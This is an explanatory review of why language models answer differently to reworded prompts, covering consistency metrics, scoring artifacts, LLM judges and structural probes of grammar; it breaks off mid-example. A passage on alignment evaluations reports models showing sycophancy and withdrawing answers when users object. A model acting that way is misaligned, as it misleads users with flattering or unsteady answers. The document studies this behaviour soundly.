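# Why language models answer differently when a prompt is reworded, and what is known about the linguistic representations they learn in pretraining

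## What prompt variation is, and what a model can learn about language in pretraining

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user types a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or the first half of a sentence, and the model computes which words are likely to come next. Prompt variation is any change in the wording, grammar or layout of that prompt. Many such changes leave the user's request the same, but the model's answer can still change.

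*The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) showed this with film reviews. Each prompt contained a review, a sentence such as "Do you find this movie review positive?", "Tell me if you find this movie review positive" or "You find this movie review positive", and then a choice between yes and no. Averaged over ten prompts of each kind, a small model, OPT-1.3B, was right about 88 per cent of the time with questions, 77 per cent with orders and 65 per cent with statements, so its verdict on many reviews depended on the wording. A bare statement is an odd way to ask for an answer, but accuracy differed by eleven points even between questions and orders, which are both ordinary ways to ask for the same thing.

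A meaning-preserving rewording is a prompt variation that would not change a competent reader's answer. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or scores change under such rewording. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) defined consistency as behaviour that stays the same under meaning-preserving changes to the input, and found it poor in every model tested.

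The definition refers to a competent reader because it can be hard to tell whether two wordings mean the same thing. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Llama 3.1. When asked which actor played Newman in the sitcom *Seinfeld*, the model answered Wayne Knight, but when a rewording asked outright for the actor's name, it answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star", which is not a name. That looks like a clear failure. In the other example, the original question asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet (Khartoum), and the rewording asks at which "geographical location". The model answered the rewording with Sudan's confluence, and a human reader might well have done the same.

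Even careful paraphrasing can change the meaning of a question or its answer options. The multiple-choice study *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) includes a question asking which two terms describe weather. A paraphrase turned one answer option, "wind direction and amount of erosion", into a clause about which way the wind blows and how much erosion occurs. Both annotators objected that the question had asked for terms. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues filtered their paraphrases with two separate automatic checks of meaning, and human annotators agreed with the result on 92 to 98 per cent of some 1,250 pairs. So the paraphrases themselves probably cause a little of any measured sensitivity to rewording.

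### From prompt to answer

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the model processes "The capital city of Japan is", this head's output decodes into words like "cities" and "towns". The output carries something like the topic of the request, while other heads retrieve "Tokyo".

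The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the program always picks the most probable token, the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Faghih and colleagues used this method so that any change in the answer would come from the wording rather than from random sampling.

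Pretraining sets the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the model to give a little more probability to the token that came next. (Some older models, such as RoBERTa, instead predict a masked token from the words on both sides.) This produces a base model. Post-training, for instance on instructions paired with good replies, then turns it into an assistant.

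Pretraining and instruction tuning both shape an assistant's behaviour, so tracing unsteady answers back to pretraining requires separating their effects. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, left instruction-tuned models out of their study of grammar because instruction tuning shifts next-token probabilities in ways that depend on the task. Leidinger and colleagues tested models with and without instruction tuning and found that wording mattered for both.

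### Likely sentences and grammatical sentences

A model that gives a probability to each next token also gives one to any whole sentence. This string probability is the product of the token probabilities, each computed given the words before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here are three short sentences with invented figures.

| Sentence | "The" | Noun | Verb | Full stop | Product |
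|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs bark. | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The dogs barks. | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The walruses bark. | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The two sentences about dogs form a minimal pair because they differ in one small respect and only one of them is grammatical. The grammatical sentence is 60 times as probable as the other, and nearly all of that difference comes from the verb. Researchers usually take logarithms because products of probabilities shrink so fast. The natural logs are about −15.0 for the grammatical sentence and −19.1 for the ungrammatical one.

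The product alone doesn't show whether a sentence is grammatical. The sentence about walruses is grammatical, yet it is some 33 times less probable than "The dogs barks" because people so rarely write about walruses. The same thing happens in real models. People seldom write about more than one moon, and *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

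The same mismatch shows up in human language. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a very improbable string when he coined it in the 1950s, yet English speakers still hear it as well formed. Conversely, Wang and colleagues cite "The key to the cabinets are on the table", a common mistake that people make because the plural "cabinets" comes right before the verb. They think this sentence is almost certainly more likely to occur than a long, correct one about a key too rusted for its keyhole.

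Hu and colleagues give an account of why minimal pairs work anyway. They treat a sentence as the product of two hidden causes, the message *m* that a writer wants to convey and whether the writer realises it grammatically (*g* is 1 or 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages and both values of g

Suppose a writer makes a slip with a small probability ε, and K different slips are possible at that point. If P(m) is the probability of the message, the correct sentence has a probability of about P(m) × (1 − ε), and a version with one particular slip has a probability of about P(m) × ε × (1 − ε) / K. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(m) and leaves a ratio of K/ε. Minimal pairs are useful because both sentences carry the same message, so the ratio of their probabilities mostly reflects grammar.

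When two sentences express different messages, P(m) no longer cancels. If K/ε were 1,000, a grammatical sentence would be less probable than an ungrammatical version of any sentence whose message was more than a thousand times as common. Critics of probability-based tests have complained that no single threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. On this account, there is no reason to expect such a threshold, whatever the model has learned about grammar.

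Hu and colleagues simplify this framework by treating the writer's choice of phrasing as part of the message. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event, but they count as two messages, each with its own probability. This seems right for a model of text, because people prefer some phrasings and a good predictor should reflect that. Two wordings of a question therefore need not be equally probable. But users want the same answer whichever wording they choose, and it is not obvious that training a model to predict text accurately achieves this.

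### Three claims about a representation

To continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is", a model needs information that "key" is singular when it predicts the verb. A linguistic representation is a pattern in the model's hidden states that corresponds to a linguistic property, such as grammatical number or which word depends on which. Writers often say that a model "represents" number without specifying which of three claims they mean, and each claim needs different evidence.

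The weakest claim is that the property is *readable*, meaning that someone with the hidden states can work out from them whether "key" is singular. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to make that prediction. Wang and colleagues, for instance, could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with a linear probe on base models, even though nobody had trained those models to sort sentences that way. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with string probability. But hidden states carry a lot of information about a text, and a successful probe does not show that the rest of the model uses the information the probe picks up.

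To test the stronger claim that the model *uses* the property, researchers have to change the model's activations. If copying the relevant activations from a run on "The keys" into a run on "The key" (activation patching) makes the model switch from "is" to "are", then those activations help determine the verb.

The strongest claim is that a fault in the representation causes a failure under rewording. A model might represent grammatical number well and use that representation everywhere, yet still answer a reworded question incorrectly for unrelated reasons. To support this claim, researchers would have to show that the representation is weaker, missing or different under the wording that fails, and that restoring it also restores the correct answer.

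Yang and colleagues come close to this with a question about who makes the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*. Some prompts produce the right answer, Dodge, while others produce "The Blues Brothers", apparently through association alone. Across their tasks, the attention heads whose outputs name the task (lexical task heads) were on average less active under failing prompts, and boosting them fixed some of the failures. But the representation that was too weak here was of the *task*, which is different from a representation of grammar. They also report a third answer, "America", from a prompt whose examples paired Siri with Apple but the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea. A reader could reasonably interpret that prompt as asking for a country, so it isn't a rewording that preserves meaning.

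### The argument under test

A model's answers may change with a prompt's wording because of how the model learns to represent language in pretraining. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, so the model can represent grammar and meaning in any way that predicts well. Two wordings of the same question may therefore produce different internal states, and if later layers treat those states differently, the model may give different answers.

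Pretraining prescribes no particular representation, since the training objective is defined only over tokens. *Position* (2026) argues for optimising models for self-consistency and treats agreement across paraphrases as a goal in its own right, which would be unnecessary if training on prediction already ensured it. According to *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a perfect world model would behave identically when given logically equivalent phrasings. But language models are pretrained to predict text, and differences in wording help with prediction because they often indicate who is writing and in what setting.

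Pretraining may still push a model towards treating paraphrases alike, even though nothing guarantees it, because doing so may help the model predict text. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) gives some evidence for this. It compares RoBERTa models that were pretrained on between one million and about 30 billion tokens and then fine-tuned identically. Models pretrained on more text were more accurate and answered more consistently across paraphrases. These models are small and of an older type, and the results don't show where the trend levels off, but they count against the idea that meaning has no bearing on prediction.

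Showing that two wordings lead to different internal states requires measurements inside base models. Any two different strings produce somewhat different hidden states, so the measurements must test whether the states differ in something that should be the same for both wordings, such as who did what to whom. Faghih and colleagues suggest that equivalent questions may land in different regions of a model's representation space and trigger different retrieval paths. They offer this as a likely explanation, but their experiments measure answers rather than internal states.

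Showing that different internal states cause different answers requires the same kind of intervention as the fault claim, and it also requires ruling out more ordinary causes. The paraphrase may have changed the meaning, post-training may have tied a habit to a particular phrasing, or the model may have the right answer but fail to give it in the required format.

Our limited knowledge of models' representations may explain why nobody can predict which rewording will fail, or repair the failure with confidence. But it does not make a model answer wrongly, so a looser version of the argument, that models are brittle because we know too little about their representations, cannot be right as it stands.

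### Reworded prompts and out-of-distribution inputs

Prompt sensitivity is different from failure on unfamiliar input, though people often confuse the two. An input is out-of-distribution if it differs systematically from the training text, for instance in how it pairs a sentence pattern with a subject matter. This depends on how a prompt compares with the training text, whereas rewording is a relation between two prompts. Two everyday phrasings of a question can both be familiar and still get different answers. A prompt can also be unfamiliar without being a rewording of another. For example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" used a very common sentence pattern to combine words that nobody had put together before.

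The two overlap when a rewording swaps a familiar phrasing for a rare one. Razavi and colleagues suggest this as one possible source of prompt sensitivity, with the model handling prompts close to its training examples but struggling with slight changes it has not seen. But Leidinger and colleagues tested for this pattern and found no general link between accuracy and how probable the prompt was or how common its words were. Rare synonyms often did better than common ones. With "evaluation" in place of "review", for example, OPT-1.3B did slightly better on one set of reviews and worse on another.

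Prompt probability is a proxy for how often a wording appeared in the training text. Few developers publish that text, so for most models outsiders can't check whether a given wording was in it, or how often it appeared alongside a given topic.

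## How much a model's answers change when the prompt is reworded

Studies disagree about how sensitive language models are to wording, partly because they measure different things. Some researchers compare a model's overall accuracy under several wordings. Others check whether the wording changes which model scores highest, or whether each answer stays the same. A model can look consistent by one measure but not by another.

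### Measures of sensitivity

Most experiments start from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers either reword the questions or put them into different templates, which are versions of the instructions and layout around a question. They then measure the model's accuracy for each version. The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. The standard deviation describes how far the accuracies typically lie from their average, so one odd template affects it less than it affects the spread.

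Both figures can miss changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions under wordings A and B and gets 80 right each time, but only 70 of the questions are right under both. Then it gets ten right only under A and another ten right only under B. Its accuracy is the same, but 20 answers change between right and wrong when a user switches wordings.

Item-level agreement counts these individual changes. In the example, the two wordings agree on 80 questions: 70 that the model gets right both times and ten that it gets wrong both times. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. If success under A had nothing to do with success under B, the model would still be right both times on about 64 questions and wrong both times on about four. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

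κ = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa measures the same thing for more than two sets of answers.

Someone choosing between models may care more about their order than about their scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of K models under two wordings, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks:

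ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

If four models keep the same order when the prompt is reworded, Spearman's ρ is 1. If two neighbours swap places, ρ falls to 0.8, and if the order reverses completely, it falls to −1. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. Neither measure changes if every model's score drops by the same amount.

### Formatting, synonyms and sentence structure

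The best-known early result comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), in which Sclar and colleagues varied layout features such as letter case, spacing and the numbering of options. These trivial changes could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to Faghih and colleagues. That figure is a worst case from models that are now several generations old. But in *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues found that small formatting changes still altered GPT-4o's predictions, and they traced the changes to the model's hidden states.

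In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested changes in vocabulary separately from changes in grammar. They used 23 models, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and three benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. SQuAD requires a model to find the answer to a question in a passage. AMEGA requires it to write free-form answers about clinical cases, with up to 50 points for following medical guidelines.

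For the vocabulary version, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters replaced words with synonyms. For the grammar version, a parser identified the parts of each sentence's main clause, and the Llama model rearranged them, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. Synonyms hurt performance more than grammar changes did on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new grammar | Kendall's τ with synonyms | Kendall's τ with new grammar |
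|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer, %) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The models' ranking on MMLU barely changed even though their scores fell, because most lost similar amounts. Rankings were less stable on the other two benchmarks. On SQuAD, for instance, GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th place when only the grammar changed.

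Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract grammar, but their own example gives some reason for doubt. The original question was which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right option was "Hierarchy of needs". In the synonym version, this became "Ladder of necessities", while a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are established terms, and a student who had learned them might well struggle with the replacements.

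The Llama model had instructions to preserve technical terms, but the paper reports no human check that it did. The 7.72-point loss therefore combines sensitivity to wording with damage to the questions, in unknown proportions. This also makes the comparison between vocabulary and grammar less fair. In the Maslow example, the grammar version left all four options unchanged. The grammar results are therefore a better guide to the effect of rewording that preserves meaning, and they show a much smaller loss, at least in average scores.

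### How scoring can exaggerate sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The models were four open ones with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They generated every answer by taking the model's most probable next token at each step.

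The open models were scored in two ways on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In log-likelihood scoring, a program looks up the probability that the model gives to each answer option and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. In the other method, the model wrote a reply and a second model, the judge, decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

The scoring method greatly affected how much accuracy varied between templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge scored the answers, average accuracy was 90 per cent and the standard deviation was only 0.5 points, so the best and worst of the 12 templates differed by at most about 2.5 points.

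The templates suggest one way log-likelihood scoring can go wrong. One template calls for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", another ends with "Response:", and several number the options instead of lettering them. If a model is about to write "I have chosen option B", the letter B may be a very improbable first token. Comparing the probabilities of four improbable letters then gives little evidence of which option the model would have named.

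Model rankings also became steadier. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA (another set of science questions) and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). At 0.50, the order of the models still changes considerably between templates. Hua and colleagues also report higher correlations for all seven models, such as 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, but these can't be compared directly with the log-likelihood results, which cover only the four open models. On ARC-Challenge, the three proprietary models all scored above the open ones, and a gap like that makes a ranking less likely to change.

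Carefully designed automatic scoring can work well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the scoring program simplified mathematical expressions and recognised equivalent ones, and rankings were as steady as with a judge (0.96 in both cases). Newer models don't explain the improvement with a judge. When Hua and colleagues tested the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, its standard deviation fell from 0.14 with automatic scoring to 0.02 with a judge.

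### When the format itself matters

A judge that checks only for the right answer will accept a reply in the wrong format. That is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but a program that needs "Yes" or "No" can't use a paragraph of discussion. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, describe failures of this kind, in which a model given an equivalent prompt stops replying in the form the task requires. This is a change in behaviour even if the model's answer is still right.

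Asking for a format can also make the answer itself worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that requests for structured output lowered reasoning and writing performance in every open-weight model tested, while recent closed models showed little of this effect. Most of the loss came from the request in the prompt, and blocking tokens that would break the format added little to it. Accuracy mostly recovered when models answered freely and then reformatted the answer.

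The requested format can change a model's answer even when no answer is scored as wrong. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used open requests such as "Name a tree" and asked for the reply either in ordinary prose or in JSON, a format that software can read. With 20 samples per request, it found that asking for JSON significantly shifted 53 per cent of the answers that models stably gave in ordinary chat. A person would have little reason to name a different tree because the reply had to be in JSON.

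### Steady accuracy with changing answers

Hua and colleagues collected human labels that show changes poor scoring can't explain. For each benchmark, three students judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The table shows how often the verdict was the same under every template and how well the students agreed with one another.

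| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates | Agreement among students (Fleiss' κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 0.99 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 0.91 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 0.69 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.89 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 0.78 |
| All six | | 73% | 0.90 |

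Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But on 27 per cent of the questions, a model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, this happened with nearly half. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was almost constant, yet its success on one question in seven depended on the template, so gains and losses must have largely cancelled out.

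The 27 per cent figure has several limitations. A question counts as unstable after a single slip in 12 attempts. On NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, the students often disagreed with one another, so some of the apparent changes may come from their labels. The worked examples in the MATH prompts changed along with the wording. Gemma-2 may also have been guessing at many of the GPQA questions, in which case small changes could easily change its answer. The changes are still real for a user, but a template can change an answer even when the model didn't firmly know the right one.

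These templates changed the instructions around a question, but Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself. In 13 models, they also found that accuracy stayed steady while individual answers changed. The table gives some of their results on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, with about eight paraphrases per problem. A problem's majority verdict is "right" or "wrong", whichever occurs more often across its wordings.

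| Model | Accuracy with original wording | Accuracy by majority verdict | Problems where the majority verdict differs from the original one | Problems right under some wordings and wrong under others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 94.2% | 92.4% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.8% | 90.7% | 5.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 77.8% | 74.5% | 13.7% | 34.0% |
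| Qwen 3 0.6B | 62.7% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |

Qwen 3 4B's results closely resemble the invented example with wordings A and B. Its accuracy changed by only a tenth of a point, but the verdict changed on more than 5% of problems. Rigid answer matching probably didn't cause this, because the scoring treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same.

A more serious worry is that some paraphrases may alter the problem. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter, which kept a paraphrase only if GPT-5 as well as GPT-4.1-mini judged it equivalent to the original. The share of problems where the majority verdict differed from the original one fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama-3 8B it barely changed, from 13.7 to 13.1 per cent. So for the two stronger models, faulty paraphrases may have caused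 between a third and a half of these changed verdicts.

All 13 models also scored three to six points lower on GSM8K when averaged across wordings than on the original wording alone, and the same flaw could explain much of this loss. Human annotators disagreed with the original filter on nearly 8 per cent of the GSM8K pairs they checked, which would be enough to produce a loss of that size. Most of the loss also disappears under the majority verdict, where one bad paraphrase has little effect. Familiarity with the benchmark's published wording is another possible cause.

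The study's largest figures come from factual questions and need careful interpretation. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9 per cent both with the original wording and by majority verdict, but the two verdicts differed on 23 per cent of the questions. A verdict could be correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of those differences were switches between a wrong answer and no answer, which matter less than losing a right one.

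Faghih and colleagues also counted how often a model was right under at least one wording. Counting this way raised accuracy by about 30 points over the original wording in some cases. They argue that lucky guesses are rare when a model has to write out an answer, so one success is good evidence that the model has the knowledge. That seems fair for an obscure name or date but is less convincing for arithmetic, where a model with an unreliable method may sometimes succeed. The count also rises as researchers try more wordings.

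### Judges that depend on their own wording

Using a model as a judge removes one source of error but may add another, because the judge has a prompt too. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five judge models, 12 datasets and several grading tasks. They used the original and four paraphrases of each judge prompt, with almost no randomness in the output. For example, they reworded a question about whether a response is understandable as one about whether it is clear and easy to comprehend.

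Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 between five runs of a judge with the same prompt, but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. Agreement across wordings was highest (0.69) when judges checked whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied. It was lowest for the overall quality of a dialogue response (0.26) and for open-ended replies graded from one to ten (0.28). Kappa in its usual form treats a 7 and an 8 as a full disagreement, so the figure for ten-point grading understates how close the grades were.

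For comparison, Subasic and colleagues had ten people grade 650 items using the same reworded instructions. Their agreement was 0.80 by Fleiss' kappa, but only 0.63 by Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure. Annotators rated the equivalence of the judge prompts at 76 out of 100, so some of the paraphrases may have changed the task slightly, but the gap between people and models is still large.

In one control experiment, the judges ran with an unchanged prompt but a more ordinary amount of randomness (a temperature of 0.7), and agreement between runs fell to 0.39. Running the same prompt twice at this temperature can therefore change a judge's scores about as much as rewording it does.

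Rewording the judge's prompt can also change which model ranks first. Subasic and colleagues had one judge rank four models under five wordings. When the judge graded answers to SQuAD questions for correctness, the rankings from different wordings agreed only weakly (average Kendall's τ of 0.18), and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. In one of the conversation tasks, the ranking never changed. Each ranking was based on only 100 samples per task, so models with similar scores could easily switch ranks.

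This doesn't overturn the main result from Hua and colleagues, because their judge was given the correct answer and only had to check whether a reply matched it. Judges that grade quality on a scale have no such reference answer to keep their grades consistent. On ARC-Challenge, a second judge produced nearly identical accuracies, and across the six benchmarks the first judge agreed closely with the students (κ = 0.92).

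### Opinions and alignment evaluations

For the many prompts that have no correct answer, researchers can measure only consistency. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, asked five models 200 opinion questions, with five paraphrases of each question, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. In the most consistent models, about 90% of answers matched the majority answer to the question.

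Raw consistency overstates how stable a model's answers are if the model nearly always says yes. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had fairly high consistency, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.31 between their answers to the original questions and to the paraphrases. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner.

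The paraphrases also differ in meaning. One question asks whether higher education should be free for students, and its paraphrases include whether governments should eliminate tuition fees and whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". A thoughtful person could agree that this would be fair but still oppose eliminating fees, so perfect consistency isn't the right standard for this set.

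A rewording that accidentally changes what the prompt asks for can make results very misleading. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined whether a model withdraws its answer when a user objects, using five paraphrases of each kind of objection. Graders counted the answer as abandoned in 0.9 per cent of cases under one paraphrase and in 25 to 30 per cent under three others, which had dropped an explicit request to reconsider or double-check.

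Graders also scored some replies wrongly. When the user claimed that the model's friends disagreed, models replied that they had no friends, and graders counted this as giving up the answer. In a second round of grading, between 50 and 99 per cent of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, were such replies. The apparent effect of wording had come largely from a change in content and a mistake in grading.

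Similar problems affect alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers and users would want. In mid-2026, a small team spent five days rewording prompts from three such evaluations: one of honesty, one of attempts at persuasion, and one the team wrote itself to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team tested 14 models on 26 variations of the prompts, from typos and formatting to changes of tone and sentiment, and used other models as judges.

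The hypotheses were that larger models would change their answers less, and that changes of tone or sentiment would matter more than surface changes. The results confirmed neither. Effects differed between models and between evaluations, and a model's responses often varied even when the prompt stayed the same. There were only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, so any pattern might be specific to those few scenarios. Many scores were also close to the top or bottom of the scale, where they had little room to move.

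Rewording did seem to affect the models' answers in the sycophancy test, where almost all the models' answers varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt. This was less clear in the other two tests. Presenting a request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. But this was one pattern picked out of many combinations, a few weak Llama models accounted for much of the trend, and a hypothetical request is arguably a different request rather than a rewording. Because the data were so noisy, the failure to confirm the hypotheses is only weak evidence against them.

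### Model size, reasoning and newer models

Larger models in the same family tend to answer factual and mathematical questions more consistently when the wording changes. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3 and found that accuracy and consistency generally rose with size. On GSM8K, the share of problems that a model got right under some wordings and wrong under others fell from 48 per cent in the smallest model to 16 per cent in the largest. Part of this drop reflects ability, since a model that can solve a problem easily is less likely to get it wrong under any wording.

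Kostić and colleagues found that when words were replaced with synonyms, larger models lost less on SQuAD and AMEGA but more on MMLU, where the correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its loss of accuracy was 0.84. They conclude that scale can sometimes make a model more fragile. A simpler explanation is that weak models had little accuracy to lose. On the original MMLU questions, Gemma-3-270m scored 13 per cent and Llama-3.2-1B scored 26 per cent, while random guessing among four options would give 25, and the synonyms hardly changed either model's score. All 18 models that started above 60 per cent lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, with no obvious advantage for small or large ones.

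Reasoning at length before answering made the Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent in tests by Faghih and colleagues, but considerable instability remained. Alhetelah and Ahmad also found DeepSeek Reasoner among the steadiest of the five models they tested, and they attribute steadiness more to reasoning design and post-training than to size. Their comparison can't separate these causes, because the models differ in many ways and the developers of three of them haven't disclosed their size. In tests by Kostić and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, which both reason before they answer, lost 9.3 and 9.7 points on MMLU when synonyms replaced words in the questions. Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason first, lost 9.3. If the synonyms damaged many of those questions, though, reasoning could have done little to prevent the losses.

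There is less evidence for the newest models. In the three studies that scored right and wrong answers under controlled rewording, the most recent models are GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Qwen 3 family, and none of the studies includes a flagship model released in 2026. The work on judges extends to Kimi-K2.5. Subasic and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, but they measured how well the two models agreed with each other, not whether rewording the prompt changes the scores GPT-5.1 gives. The alignment test included frontier models from mid-2026, but it used too few prompts to establish how steady they are.

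## What grammar can be read from a model's hidden states

To test whether weak representations of grammar make a model's answers change when a prompt is reworded, researchers must first measure those representations. They usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a grammatical property from hidden states. A probe can show that the property is readable from those states, but not that the language model uses it. Even a probe's success at reading the property needs checking, because the probe can learn a good deal of grammar from its own training.

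### Recovering a sentence's structure

Linguists often describe a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. In "The key to the cabinets rusted", "key" depends on "rusted" as its subject, "The" and "cabinets" depend on "key", and "to" and "the" depend on "cabinets". These links form a dependency tree. "Key" and "rusted" are adjacent in the tree, though three words separate them in the sentence.

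In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which recovers such trees from hidden states. It relies on tree distance, the number of links on the path between two words. "The" and "to" are three links apart, for example, because the path runs through "key" and "cabinets". The probe takes the hidden states of two words, hᵢ and hⱼ, subtracts one from the other, multiplies the result by a matrix B, and adds up the squares of the numbers that come out:

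predicted distance between words i and j = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Multiplying by B is a linear map, meaning that each number that comes out is a weighted sum of the numbers that went in. Training adjusts only the weights in B. For a sentence of n words with true tree distances dᵢⱼ, it tries to make this error small:

error = (1/n²) × Σ |dᵢⱼ − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|, summed over all pairs of words

The distances are squared because squared distances can match a tree exactly. They do so if each link has its own coordinate, which is 1 for every word whose path from "rusted" crosses that link and 0 for all others.

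| Word | rusted–key | key–The | key–cabinets | cabinets–to | cabinets–the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rusted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cabinets | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"The" and "to" differ in three columns, so their squared distance is 3, the same as their tree distance. Unsquared distances can't match the tree distances here. The words "key", "to" and "the" are each one link from "cabinets" and two links from one another, so "cabinets" would have to lie halfway between each pair, which is impossible for three separate points.

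A trained probe gives approximate distances between words, and a program builds a tree from them. The program joins the closest pair of words, then the next closest, skips any pair whose link would form a loop, and stops when all the words are connected. As an invented example, suppose a probe gave these distances, with every other pair further apart.

| Pair | True tree distance | Distance from the probe |
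|---|---|---|
| the, cabinets | 1 | 0.8 |
| The, key | 1 | 0.9 |
| to, cabinets | 1 | 1.1 |
| cabinets, rusted | 2 | 1.2 |
| key, cabinets | 1 | 1.3 |
| key, rusted | 1 | 1.6 |

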